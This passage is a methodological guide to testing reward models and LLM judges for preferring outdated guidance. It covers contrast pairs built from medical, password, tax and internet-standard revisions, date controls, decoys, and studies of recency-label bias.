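Zeng and colleagues started with 3,411 sequences of guidelines on related topics and had GPT-5 identify the cases where one document directly revised another. A similar title and a later date were not enough. From 379 pairs of documents with usable full texts, GPT-5 then extracted 1,849 possible changes in recommendations. In a separate step, it checked that each version supported the wording attributed to it, that both addressed the same clinical question, and that the change was substantive. The 1,709 changes that passed belong to 275 guideline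 lineages, each a series of successive versions of one guideline. This is a sensible way to draft change records in bulk, but human experts did not check the whole collection. The records also give only the year each version was published, which is too coarse for a case like the standard deduction.

Each revision has one of 12 types. The most common is an addition (541). Other revisions change diagnosis (177), procedure (164), dose or schedule (152), strength or certainty (149), a threshold (116) or monitoring (76). Some expand the population (104) or restrict it (65). The rest are removals (75), replacements (73) and revisions that fit no other type (17).

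Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully incorporated only 77.9% of the revisions when given the new evidence, and the 11 open-weight models ranged from 50.7% to 67.5%. Neither size nor medical training solved the problem. Going from the 4-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised full incorporation by 4.7 points, and the larger of two medical models, MedGemma-27B, reached only 60.4%. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of responses and judged that 61 of the 144 that fell short of full incorporation were clinically incorrect.

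Zeng and colleagues also broke down the smallest Qwen3 model's results by type of change. The model kept outdated content in 10.7% of responses to changes of strength or certainty, 10.6% for population expansions and 9.2% for population restrictions, but only 3.0% for additions. After adjusting for factors such as text length and the years between versions, they found that the odds of keeping old content were 4.4 times as high for changes of strength or certainty as for additions (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5). Changes of procedure also had higher odds than additions.

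Additions differ partly by definition, because they introduce recommendations that the earlier guideline lacked and so usually leave little old guidance to keep. The counts are also small, at 16 of 149 responses (10.7%) and 6 of 65 (9.2%). Full incorporation ranged from 41.1% for replacements to 72.0% for removals, but the overall differences between types could have been due to chance (P = 0.068). An instruction to prioritize the new evidence lowered the share of responses with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had no clear effect on full incorporation. It is unknown whether a reward model would show the same pattern.

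Even so, the results are a good reason to stratify tests by type of change, setting a number of items for each type and reporting each type separately. Suppose a reward model preferred the old answer at the rates just given for additions and changes of strength. Its overall rate would be about 4.5% on a test set with 80% additions and about 9.2% on one with 80% changes of strength. Two teams could test the same model and reach quite different conclusions because they had collected different revisions.

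Additions need separate treatment. They make up almost a third of ChronoEvo, and many have no old recommendation to put in a contrast pair. The old answer would have to leave out the new advice, so a reward model might score it higher only because it is shorter. Changes of strength and population should probably get more items than their share of all revisions, because old content seems more likely to survive there and because small groups give imprecise results. For example, six failures in 65 items are compatible with a true failure rate from about 4% to 19%.

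Some revisions belong to more than one type. The mammography change widened the population recommended for screening, and it also strengthened an existing recommendation for women in their forties. ChronoEvo allows only one type per revision. In a change record, the tester can enter a main type for the stratified results and list any others beside it, as long as they do both before scoring any answers.

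## Writing answer pairs from old and new guidance

A change record contains the old and new rules, but a reward model scores whole answers, so testing the model requires a contrast pair. This is a pair of answers to the same prompt that differ only in whether they follow the old or the new guidance. Any other difference, such as an extra sentence or a friendlier tone, could also explain why one answer scores higher.

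### From a record to a full pair

The prompt should be one that somebody might actually send, and it should fall clearly within the record. For the password record, the person asking needs to be setting up a system that checks passwords centrally, at an organisation that NIST's guidelines bind. The system should also be new, because the transition period for existing systems is in doubt. This prompt meets those conditions:

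> It's 9 March 2026. I'm writing the password policy for a new staff portal at a US federal agency, and our server will check the passwords. Do NIST's digital identity guidelines let us make everyone change their password every 90 days?

It's worth writing each prompt both with a date, as here, and without one. The undated version shows which answer the reward model prefers by default, which matters because people seldom mention the date. The tester has to log the day of an undated test, since nothing else determines which answer is right. A word like "current" is probably a poor substitute for a date, judging by Hossain and colleagues' results on office holders. The rest of the prompt shouldn't depend on the year, so that the same pair can also serve as a date control.

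The easiest way to write the answers is to draft the new one from the exact wording in the record, then make the old one by copying it and changing only what the revision changed. The table also includes a mixed answer, which mentions the revision but keeps the old rule.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| New | NIST's digital identity guidelines prohibit this. A service must not make people change their passwords on a fixed schedule, so a portal with a 90-day rule would not conform. You do have to require a change if there is evidence of a compromise. |
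| Old | NIST's digital identity guidelines discourage this. A service should not make people change their passwords on a fixed schedule, but a portal with a 90-day rule could still conform. You do have to require a change if there is evidence of a compromise. |
| Mixed | NIST tightened its digital identity guidelines on this in 2025. A service should not make people change their passwords on a fixed schedule, but a portal with a 90-day rule could still conform. You do have to require a change if there is evidence of a compromise. |

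The new and old answers each have 43 words and differ in only five. The last sentence is the same in both because both versions of the guidelines require a change after a compromise. If the old answer left that sentence out, it would be wrong under the old guideline, and a reward model could score it lower for the omission.

An expert then checks the answers against the source texts. Ideally, the expert sees one answer at a time, without labels, and judges whether it would have been correct in June 2024 and whether it is correct on 9 March 2026. The old answer should be correct only on the first date, and the new answer only on the second. If the expert objects to anything else, such as the word "conform", the tester should fix it in both answers. A language model is a risky replacement for the expert because it may have learned the old rule.

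### The tax and mammography pairs

The two answers in the tax pair can differ in just one number. In the prompt, dated 2 March 2026, a single 34-year-old who isn't blind or a dependent asks about the standard deduction for a 2025 federal return. The new answer gives $15,750 and the old one gives $15,000.

If the answers also calculate taxable income, that figure has to change too. On an income of $60,000, it would be $44,250 under the new rule and $45,000 under the old one. A tester who changed only the deduction would leave a subtraction error in the old answer, and a reward model might penalise the error rather than the outdated amount.

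In the mammography example, a 42-year-old woman at average risk asks in June 2024 what the USPSTF recommends for her. The new answer is that the USPSTF recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40. The old answer is that it recommends one every two years from age 50, and that whether to start earlier is an individual decision.

Tone and confidence are harder to match here because the old recommendation is more tentative than the new one. Removing every hedge from the old answer would misstate it, but the tester can still match how confidently each answer reports the recommendation. Both can open with "The Task Force recommends", but neither should open with "I believe the Task Force recommends" unless both do. The old rule also takes more words to explain. The tester could write several versions of the pair instead of padding the new answer with filler. Some versions would have a longer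 new answer and others a longer old one, so that the average lengths are about equal across the set.

Both pairs remain drafts until somebody has checked their records against the sources.

### Answers that are only partly updated

Real answers often mix old and new guidance, as they did in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model may therefore choose between a fully updated answer and a half-updated one more often than between a fully updated answer and an outdated one.

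The mixed password answer opens with the 2025 revision and then gives the 2017 rule. An expert should reject it as firmly as they would the old answer, because an agency that followed it could still adopt a 90-day rule. But a reward model that had learned to favour answers that look up to date might score it above the new answer, which doesn't mention the revision.

A fourth answer, made of the mixed answer's opening sentence and the rest of the new answer, can separate the two effects. It differs from the mixed answer in only four words, all about the rule. If the reward model scores the mixed answer above the original new answer but below this fourth one, its scores distinguish the two rules. But they also include a bonus for mentioning the revision, which is large enough here to outweigh the effect of the rule.

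Testers can base other mixed answers on the common failures in Zeng and colleagues' data, such as leaving out a condition, misstating the strength of a recommendation or applying the change to the wrong group. For mammography, a mixed answer might give the new starting age of 40 but still describe screening before 50 as an individual decision. For tax, it might mention the law of July 2025 but wrongly claim that the higher deduction starts in 2026. The tester should note which part of each answer is out of date and report mixed answers separately from clean pairs. The new answer should rank above both the old and the mixed one, but experts may disagree on which of those two is worse.

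### Real, invented and spontaneous old answers

The old answer can come from the real earlier guideline, as in the pairs above, from an invented rule, or from a language model that gives outdated advice without being asked to. The source affects what a preference for the old answer could mean.

Finding the real old guideline takes some archival work, but using it is the most direct way to test for staleness. The reward model or its base model could have learned the rule while it was in force. Vladika and colleagues' questions have the same advantage because their outdated verdicts come from real earlier reviews.

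Invented rules are quicker to produce, and a tester can make as many as needed for each type of change. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark this way in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They first called it DriftMedQA, then renamed it ConflictMedQA in the version published in November 2025. The figures here come from the earlier version and may differ slightly from the published ones.

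#### How ConflictMedQA works

Wu and colleagues took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each one they wrote a "pseudo-outdated" counterpart by hand, so that the two could not both be right. They made five kinds of change:

- the strength of the recommendation (53 pairs), such as "should recommend" instead of "may consider"
- the treatment (46), such as physical therapy instead of surgery
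- a diagnostic threshold (42), such as 7.0% instead of 6.5% for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar
- the way care is delivered (32), such as short-term instead of lifelong monitoring
- the patients covered (22), such as adults under 70 instead of under 60.

The language model Qwen2.5-72B then turned 195 recommendations, each in two versions, into 4,290 clinical scenarios. Each version had 11 scenarios, one neutral and ten with an added social or cognitive factor, such as a patient who has diagnosed himself. Seven models had to endorse or reject the recommendation in each scenario.

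GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the invented ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%, so it must have endorsed both versions in at least 64% of the scenario pairs. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, had the highest rejection rate, at 80%. GPT-4o had the best average of the two rates, at 65%, but a model that endorsed everything would average 50%. The larger models seem to have been more agreeable rather than much better at telling the versions apart. Qwen2.5-72B also wrote the scenarios, which may have made it more inclined to endorse their contents.

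Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = pairs where the model endorses both versions / pairs where it endorses at least one

Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, 0.34. Averaged across models, the ratio was highest for changes in care delivery (0.55) and treatment (0.53). The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had higher ratios than the 7-billion one in most categories, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

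#### Retrieval and preference tuning

Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. For retrieval, they added the two most similar entries from a store of the 195 current recommendations to the prompt, and these included the right entry 92% of the time. For preference tuning, they used DPO to train three small models to prefer the current version to the invented one until the models got every pair of bare recommendations right.

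Both remedies helped the models endorse current advice, but retrieval on its own made two of them worse at rejecting the invented advice. The conflict ratios of these two models show how differently the remedies worked:

| Model | No remedy | Retrieval only | Tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | Below 0.34 | 0.10 |

The combination had the best overall scores for all three tuned models. This was a favourable test, because the store and the training pairs contained exactly the recommendations that the scenarios were about. Tuning alone helped Llama-3-8B surprisingly little. The model had memorised the right answer to every pair, but when the recommendations appeared in a clinical story, it still endorsed both versions almost as often as before tuning. A reward model that ranks two bare rules correctly might therefore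 fail on realistic prompts, so it's worth writing prompts like the one about the staff portal.

None of these models was acting as a reward model, and each scenario contained only one recommendation, so a model could endorse both versions of a pair. A reward model that gives both versions a high score may still rank the current one higher, and only a direct comparison would show this. Wu and colleagues' rejection rates therefore can't be used as old-answer rates. The data are public, though, and researchers could rearrange them into pairs for a reward model to score.

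#### What an invented rule cannot show

If no guideline ever set 7.0% as the HbA1c threshold for diagnosing diabetes, a model that accepts it can't have retained it from an earlier guideline. The model may accept 7.0% because the number is plausible, perhaps because 7% is a common treatment target, or it may tend to accept whatever a scenario contains.

Rejecting an invented rule doesn't show whether a reward model has memorized outdated guidance. The model could easily reject the invented rule and still prefer a real superseded one, because the real rule may appear in thousands of textbooks, web pages and exam questions, while the invented one appears in none. An expert also has to check that the invented rule isn't another authority's current advice.

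Invented rules are still useful as a comparison. For the tax pair, a tester could add an answer that gives $15,500, which was never the standard deduction for a single filer. If the reward model scores $15,000 above $15,750 but scores $15,500 below it, a likely explanation is that the model learned the earlier amount in training. If it scores both wrong amounts above the right one, it may not have learned the new amount, or it may give higher scores to lower or rounder numbers.

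#### Answers that models write unprompted

A tester can sample many responses to the prompt from a policy model, without telling it to follow the old rule, and keep the ones that follow it anyway. These resemble the responses a reward model scores in use, and they may also be harder for it to judge.

Malik and colleagues found some evidence of this while building the factuality part of RewardBench 2. For each prompt, they collected ordinary answers and answers written under an added instruction to make subtle factual errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary ones, which suggests that they are good at detecting errors a model made on purpose. An old answer written for a test might be similarly easy to spot, and the test would then make a reward model look more up to date than it is.

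Another explanation is that the ordinary errors were mistakes that a language model rates as plausible, and a reward model built from a similar model would do the same. Following superseded guidance may well be a mistake of this kind, so either explanation is a reason to include spontaneous answers.

The main drawback is that ordinary errors can be scarce. Malik and colleagues would have had too few items if they had relied on them alone, so they combined 213 items with ordinary errors and 269 with errors they had induced. They also discarded around 30% of items because their two LLM judges disagreed. Zeng and colleagues found plainly outdated content in 5.9% of the smallest Qwen3 model's responses. At that rate, a tester would need about 17 responses to find one outdated answer, though a model that hadn't seen the new guideline would probably produce them more often.

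Spontaneous answers also differ from each other in many ways besides the rule. Using different models for the old and new answers would add another difference, because reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts.

A reasonable compromise is to take one spontaneous answer and edit only the rule. Half the pairs can start from a spontaneous answer that follows the old guidance and half from one that follows the new, so that neither rule always appears in the edited text.

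### The traces that editing leaves

A language model that rewrites an answer usually changes more than the tester asked for. It may also correct spelling, add headings or smooth out the tone. If every old answer is a rewrite and every new answer is an original, a reward model that scores polished text higher will appear to favor old guidance. Hand editing can bias the result the other way, because a patched sentence often reads less smoothly than the text around it.

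#### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. If y is an original answer that follows the new rule, a language model first rewrites it to follow the old rule, giving y_old, and then rewrites that text back to the new rule, giving y_new. The tester compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

effect of the new rule = average of r(x, y_new) − r(x, y_old)

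Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so any general polish should be in both and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One review opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which began "It was great to see", also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole data set, adding more typos made the single-rewrite estimates more biased, while the two-rewrite estimates stayed close to zero.

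The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the rule. The first assumption could fail for professional guidance. A rewriter that recognises the old rule as outdated might add a warning or the year to the old answer, and these additions wouldn't cancel out. It might also get the rule wrong when it rewrites the answer back, so the expert has to check y_new as well. Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average, so the method can't correct an individual pair.

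Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60, so rewriting a few hundred pairs would cost little. Rewriting is probably unnecessary for a pair like the password one, where five words differ and a person has checked them all.

Reber and colleagues also found that length affected several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of longer and shorter answers suggested. They argue that the well-known bias towards length may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. Fein and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, so it's still safer to match the length of the two answers.

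The newer *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a feature that might explain why one answer outscored another, adds it to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It accepts the explanation only if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations, only 35–38% passed both checks, depending on the reward model. A tester who guesses why one answer won by reading the pair could be wrong just as often. The tester can check guidance the same way, by putting the new rule into the old answer and the old rule into the new answer, then seeing whether both scores move as expected.

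#### Surface edits that should change nothing

The opposite check keeps the rule fixed and changes only the presentation. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a reward model. It computes the margin m between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, edits the chosen answer's formatting, length, tone or repetition, and computes the new margin m′. It records the size of the shift, |m − m′|, and counts a preference flip if m′ is below zero, meaning that the rejected answer now scores higher.

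Pairs with large shifts or flips then get less weight in training. For a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on the hard part of one benchmark from 41.3% to 50.0%. A pair's sensitivity also changed as the model learned. When Liu and colleagues measured it only once, before training, the finished model did worse than one trained normally. A pair that was stable with one reward model therefore needs to be checked again with the next.

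The tester can make a few such variants of both answers in a contrast pair, for example by turning the password answers into bullet points or replacing "You do have to" with "Require". If the preferred answer changes when only the layout does, the original result is weak evidence about guidance.

The edits need stricter checks than those in DynaCF. For ordinary chat answers, Liu and colleagues accept an edit if at least 55% of the tokens overlap. They require edits to keep every number only when the answer involves mathematics or code, so an edit to a chat answer could pass and still change $15,750 to $15,000. Their tone edits also replace confident phrases with neutral ones. In the password pair, replacing "must not" with "should not" would turn the new rule into the old one. Edits to professional guidance should keep every number, date and condition, and every word that expresses the strength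 of a rule.

If the tester discards all the pairs that flip on the reward model under test, the remaining pairs will make that model's preferences look more stable than they are. It would be better to screen pairs on other reward models beforehand, or to keep the unstable pairs and report how many there were.

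## Checking that the model responds to validity and not to signs of age

A reward model can score the new answer above the old one in every contrast pair without having learned which rule is in force. It may just give higher scores to answers that look recent. If every test question is set after a guideline change, such a model gets a perfect result, because the newer answer is always right. The fault shows only on questions about an earlier date, or on questions where a newer document exists but did not replace the older one.

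### Four matched items

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes a test that exposes this. It uses Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards and related guidance. Each item asks which RFC specifies a topic as of a certain date and gives an answer that cites one RFC. An LLM judge passes or flags the answer.

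For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, on IPv6 in mobile networks, in August 2011. This replacement yields three items, and a different pair of documents supplies the decoy:

- **Fault.** The question is dated October 2026 and the answer cites RFC 6312, which is no longer in force. The judge should flag it.
- **Control.** The date is the same, but the answer cites the successor, RFC 6342. The judge should pass it.
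- **Date control.** The answer cites RFC 6312 again, but the question is dated before the replacement existed. The judge should pass it.
- **Decoy.** The answer cites RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updated without replacing. The judge should pass it.

| Item | Sound grader | Always favours the new | Always favours the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Flags it (right) | Flags it (right) | Passes it (wrong) |
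| Control | Passes it (right) | Passes it (right) | Flags it (wrong) |
| Date control | Passes it (right) | Flags it (wrong) | Passes it (right) |
| Decoy | Passes it (right) | Flags it (wrong) | Passes it (right) |

A grader that always favours the newer document would get full marks on a test with only faults and controls. The decoy is needed as well as the date control because a grader might check whether the newer document existed on the date in question but still assume that every later document replaces the earlier one. That grader would pass the date control and fail the decoy.

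Professional guidance has similar items. The password pair becomes a date control if its prompt is dated June 2024 instead of March 2026. The standard deduction can serve as a decoy, because the newest published amount as of March 2026 was the wrong one for a 2025 return. A question about what the American College of Physicians recommended in mid-2024 also works, because the Task Force's newer statement did not replace the College's advice.

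### Four judges on internet standards

Shah, Kakade and Patel drew 48 replacements from the RFC Editor's index, which records whether each document replaces an earlier one or only updates it. They used only cases in which exactly one current RFC had replaced the old one. They paired each replacement with a decoy whose documents had similar dates and whose titles resembled each other about as closely.

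The judges were three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and one open-weights model, Gemma 4 26B. Each judge saw the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence from the abstracts that named the other document or said that one had replaced the other, so the judges usually had to infer the replacement.

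A judge also had to choose a reason for each objection from a fixed list. A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited RFC and chose the reason that a later document had replaced it. A false alarm was a claim that the RFC cited in a correct answer had been replaced or did not exist yet. The table gives the results from the texts alone, with 48 items of each kind.

| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms: controls | False alarms: date controls | False alarms: decoys |
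|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

None of these judges simply favoured the newer document. Qwen 2.5 32B, a judge in an earlier pilot, did just as well on faults, catching 42 of 48, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. It flagged old citations almost regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to its prompt cut those false alarms from 43 to 5.

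Scoring objections by their reason made a large difference on the controls. Each of the four judges objected to between 10 and 22 of the 48 correct answers that cited the successor, but only one of these answers drew an objection about whether the document was in force. Shah and colleagues suspect that the judges raised the other objections because the question used the old document's title while the answer cited a document with a different number and sometimes a different title. Counting every objection would have made three of the judges look wrong on about two in five controls.

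The results on the decoys were less clear-cut. Every decoy that a judge flagged had two documents with nearly identical titles. All four judges flagged the decoy about RFC 6810, which is partly understandable because RFC 8210 introduces a new version of the same protocol and a reader might well prefer to cite it.

The judges also missed replacements more often when the title had changed. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these 15 faults, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. The judges may have relied on resemblance to identify replacements, which often works for RFCs. A successor with the same title usually repeats much of the old abstract, whereas an update usually doesn't. The decoys were not matched for resemblance, so they are only a partial check.

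A judge that relied on resemblance between old and new guidance might catch the outdated mammography answer but miss the outdated tax answer. The two Task Force statements on breast cancer screening look much alike, while the act of Congress that raised the standard deduction looks nothing like the Revenue Procedure it overrode.

### When the record has gaps

Developers can also give a judge a record of which documents have been replaced. When Shah and colleagues added a line from the correct record, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. False alarms on decoys fell to 0 for three judges and to 4 for Claude. However, a simple program that looked up each citation in the record would have caught all 48 faults without any language model, so we can learn little about the judges from this result.

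Real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record at random. For each of the 24 affected faults, the record now listed the replaced RFC as "in force". The judges still had both documents' abstracts, and had caught most of these faults from them before. The researchers also tried three other ways of presenting the same damaged record. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught.

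| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Headed as an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the "in force" line, no judge caught a fault that it had missed from the texts alone. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma raised no objection of any kind to the answers whose faults they missed, and Claude raised none to 13 of its 15. The line "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it did not bring any judge back to its earlier level.

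Catches fell again when the researchers deleted a second random half of the replacements. Gemini went from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to none. The two halves shared 12 replacements, so the second test was only partly new evidence.

#### What the warnings restored

Telling the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. After correction for multiple tests, the improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude recovered seven of its eight lost catches, but eight were too few for the change to reach significance.

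The false alarms came back too. With the plain "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged no decoys and Claude flagged 4. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged 8, Gemini 6 and Claude 7, close to their results from the texts alone. Heading the record as an unverified note had a similar effect: GPT-5.5 flagged 10, Gemini 4 and Claude 9.

Shah and colleagues conclude that these judges probably switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing one against the other. Even a careful judge could reasonably raise some more false alarms, because a record with known gaps is also weaker evidence that a decoy is in force. But it would still give the record some weight, and these judges' results on decoys look much the same as they did without the record.

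Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how many replacements are missing from the record. Suppose GPT-5.5 checks 500 answers that cite replaced documents and 500 that resemble the decoys, with the same error rates as in the study. If the record lacks 2% of replacements, the warning would help the model catch about 6 more outdated citations but add about 83 false alarms. If the record lacks half, the model would catch about 146 more, with the same number of added false alarms. Completing the record would be better than either using the warning or leaving it out.

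The silent misses may partly reflect the reply format, which gave the models no way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers later added that option, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none.

#### Limits of the study

The result on gaps comes from only 36 different replacements, and it depends on which replacements are used. In the pilot, which removed a different set, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts. Shah and colleagues therefore do not rank the judges by how much they lost. They ran each prompt only once on the three commercial judges, through a service that did not report its sampling settings.

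The study used one collection of technical standards, and abstracts rather than full texts. It tested only whole-document replacements, but professional rules often change in a single clause. The researchers deleted entries from the record at random, whereas real records tend to fail in patterns, such as missing the most recent amendments. They can't say why the judges followed the record. They disclose that an AI assistant drafted the analysis plan and wrote the test code, and that the assistant's developer also made one of the judges, Claude Opus 4.5. The answer key, however, came from the RFC Editor.

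An attempt to run the test on Indian rooftop-solar regulations shows how much it depends on a good record of which rules replaced which. There was no official list of replacements, so an AI system extracted one. Human reviewers then disagreed with the AI-built answer key on 18 of 60 candidate cases, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the judges' scores.

The RFC results also don't show whether the judges had outdated knowledge, because both documents were in the prompt. In the pilot, hiding the RFC numbers changed the number of catches by Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude by no more than two out of 24, so the judges probably weren't just recalling which numbers had been replaced. A tester has to leave the documents out of the prompt to find out what a grader has retained from training.

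### Answers that only look recent

The opposite of staleness is a preference for anything with a recent date. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested for this preference by having GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added invented dates to the prompt, describing one text as written recently, in 2025, and the other as written long ago, in 1950. They then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged.

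On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. The date never appeared in either judge's explanations, which gave clarity, completeness and similar qualities as the reasons for the choice.

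A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges with the same labels and found a preference for the 2025 label in both kinds of task. On stories, the shift ranged from 9 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 71 for Claude-3-Haiku, and no judge mentioned the date in more than 5% of explanations. On factual questions, two judges often mentioned it, Gemma-3-27B in 46% of explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

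The stories are stronger evidence of bias than the factual explanations. A factual explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that could not tell which answer was right might sensibly use the label, but it would have no such reason to prefer a story from 2025. The 75-year gap is much wider than the gap between most successive guidelines, so a label reading "2024" or "2026" could have a much smaller effect.

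Language models also tend to prefer newer-looking passages when ranking search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant to a query and asked a language model to choose the more relevant one. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, up to 25% of a model's choices reversed. In a separate test, seven models reordered lists of 100 passages with invented dates. All seven moved newer-looking passages towards the top, though the larger models generally did so less.

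Given these results, a judge's explanation is poor evidence that it checked validity. A judge could choose the current password rule because the answer mentions 2025, and then praise the answer for its accuracy. Asking for reasons helped Shah and colleagues sort relevant objections from irrelevant ones, but a stated reason may not be the one that decided the verdict. The date controls and decoys don't depend on the judge's explanation.

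### When the old law still applies

Models that answer questions can also apply a new rule too widely. Huang and colleagues tested this with TALD-Bench, a collection of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The court applied the 2021 Civil Code in half of the cases and the older statutes in the other half, usually because the events happened before the Code took effect. The model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that governed the case. Its score was the number of provisions that both it and the court named, in the right version, divided by the number that either named.

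All nine models scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, scoring 82% on new-law cases and 1.4% on old-law cases. GPT-5.4 did best on the old-law cases, with 23.7%. Depending on the model, 69–94% of errors came from applying the new law to an old-law case, and at most 14% came from the reverse mistake.

The models' errors don't seem to come mainly from a lack of knowledge. When shown a provision, the models correctly identified whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute 88–100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on abstract questions about which law applies when. But they often failed to use this knowledge when given a whole case.

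Reminding the models to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive helped considerably. At their highest effort settings, Gemini-3.1-Pro rose from 13.5% to 47.4% on old-law cases and GPT-5.4 from 23.7% to 41.6%, though Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 11.3%. Newer models have a smaller gap between old-law and new-law cases even without the reminder. Depending on the effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28–32% on old-law cases and 67–72% on new-law cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12–41% and 68–79%.

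None of these models was acting as a judge, and the cases come from one country and one legal reform. In the RFC study, by contrast, Shah and colleagues tested judges and stated the date at the start of each question, and their four main judges almost never failed a date control. The models in TALD-Bench had to work out from the facts which events mattered, and they usually got it wrong. The tasks differ in other ways too, but it seems wise for date controls to include some prompts that only imply the date, such as one from a taxpayer who is "finally filing for 2024".

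The direction of the error may depend on when the rule changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* found that models applied superseded provisions when the amendments came too late for their training data. The models in TALD-Bench finished training well after the Civil Code took effect, and they applied the Code too widely. The same reward model could therefore favour the old rule after a recent change and the new rule after an earlier one. If a tester averaged results across both changes, the errors could partly cancel and the model might look unbiased.

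### Adapting the design to a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, which means little by itself, so the tester can't ask it to pass or flag a single answer and has to turn the items into pairs. The fault and the control become the two answers to one prompt. The date control uses the same two answers with an earlier date in the prompt. The decoy needs a second answer that wrongly follows the newer document.

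| Comparison | Prompt | Answer that should score higher | Newer answer's score minus older answer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the change | 90-day password rule, March 2026 | NIST prohibits it | Positive |
| Date control | The same question, June 2024 | NIST discourages it | Negative |
| Decoy | Deduction on a 2025 return, March 2026 | $15,750, not $16,100 | Negative |

A model that always favours the newer answer, or always the older one, would give three margins of the same sign, positive for newer and negative for older. An expert has to confirm that the newer answer in each decoy is wrong. Otherwise the tester will have the same problem as with RFC 6810, where citing the newer document was defensible.

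#### Comparing margins, not scores

Only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt is meaningful, so the check can't rely on whether one answer's score falls when the date in the prompt moves past the change. A new date can raise or lower both scores together. Suppose the old password answer scores 3.1 and the new one 2.6 when the prompt is dated 2024, and they score 3.4 and 3.9 when it is dated 2026. The old answer's score has risen, but the model ranks the pair correctly on both dates, because the new answer's score minus the old one's has gone from −0.5 to +0.5.

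Such shifts between prompts can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. It then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, which can't change any ranking within a prompt. For six reward models, selecting by the adjusted scores replaced 23% to 50% of the responses originally kept.

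#### Working without reasons

When the reward model gives no reason for its scores, the tester can't tell directly whether the rule or the wording produced a margin. Date controls help because they compare the same two answers under both dates. A fixed preference for one answer's wording would add the same amount to both margins, so it could not change the sign from one date to the other.

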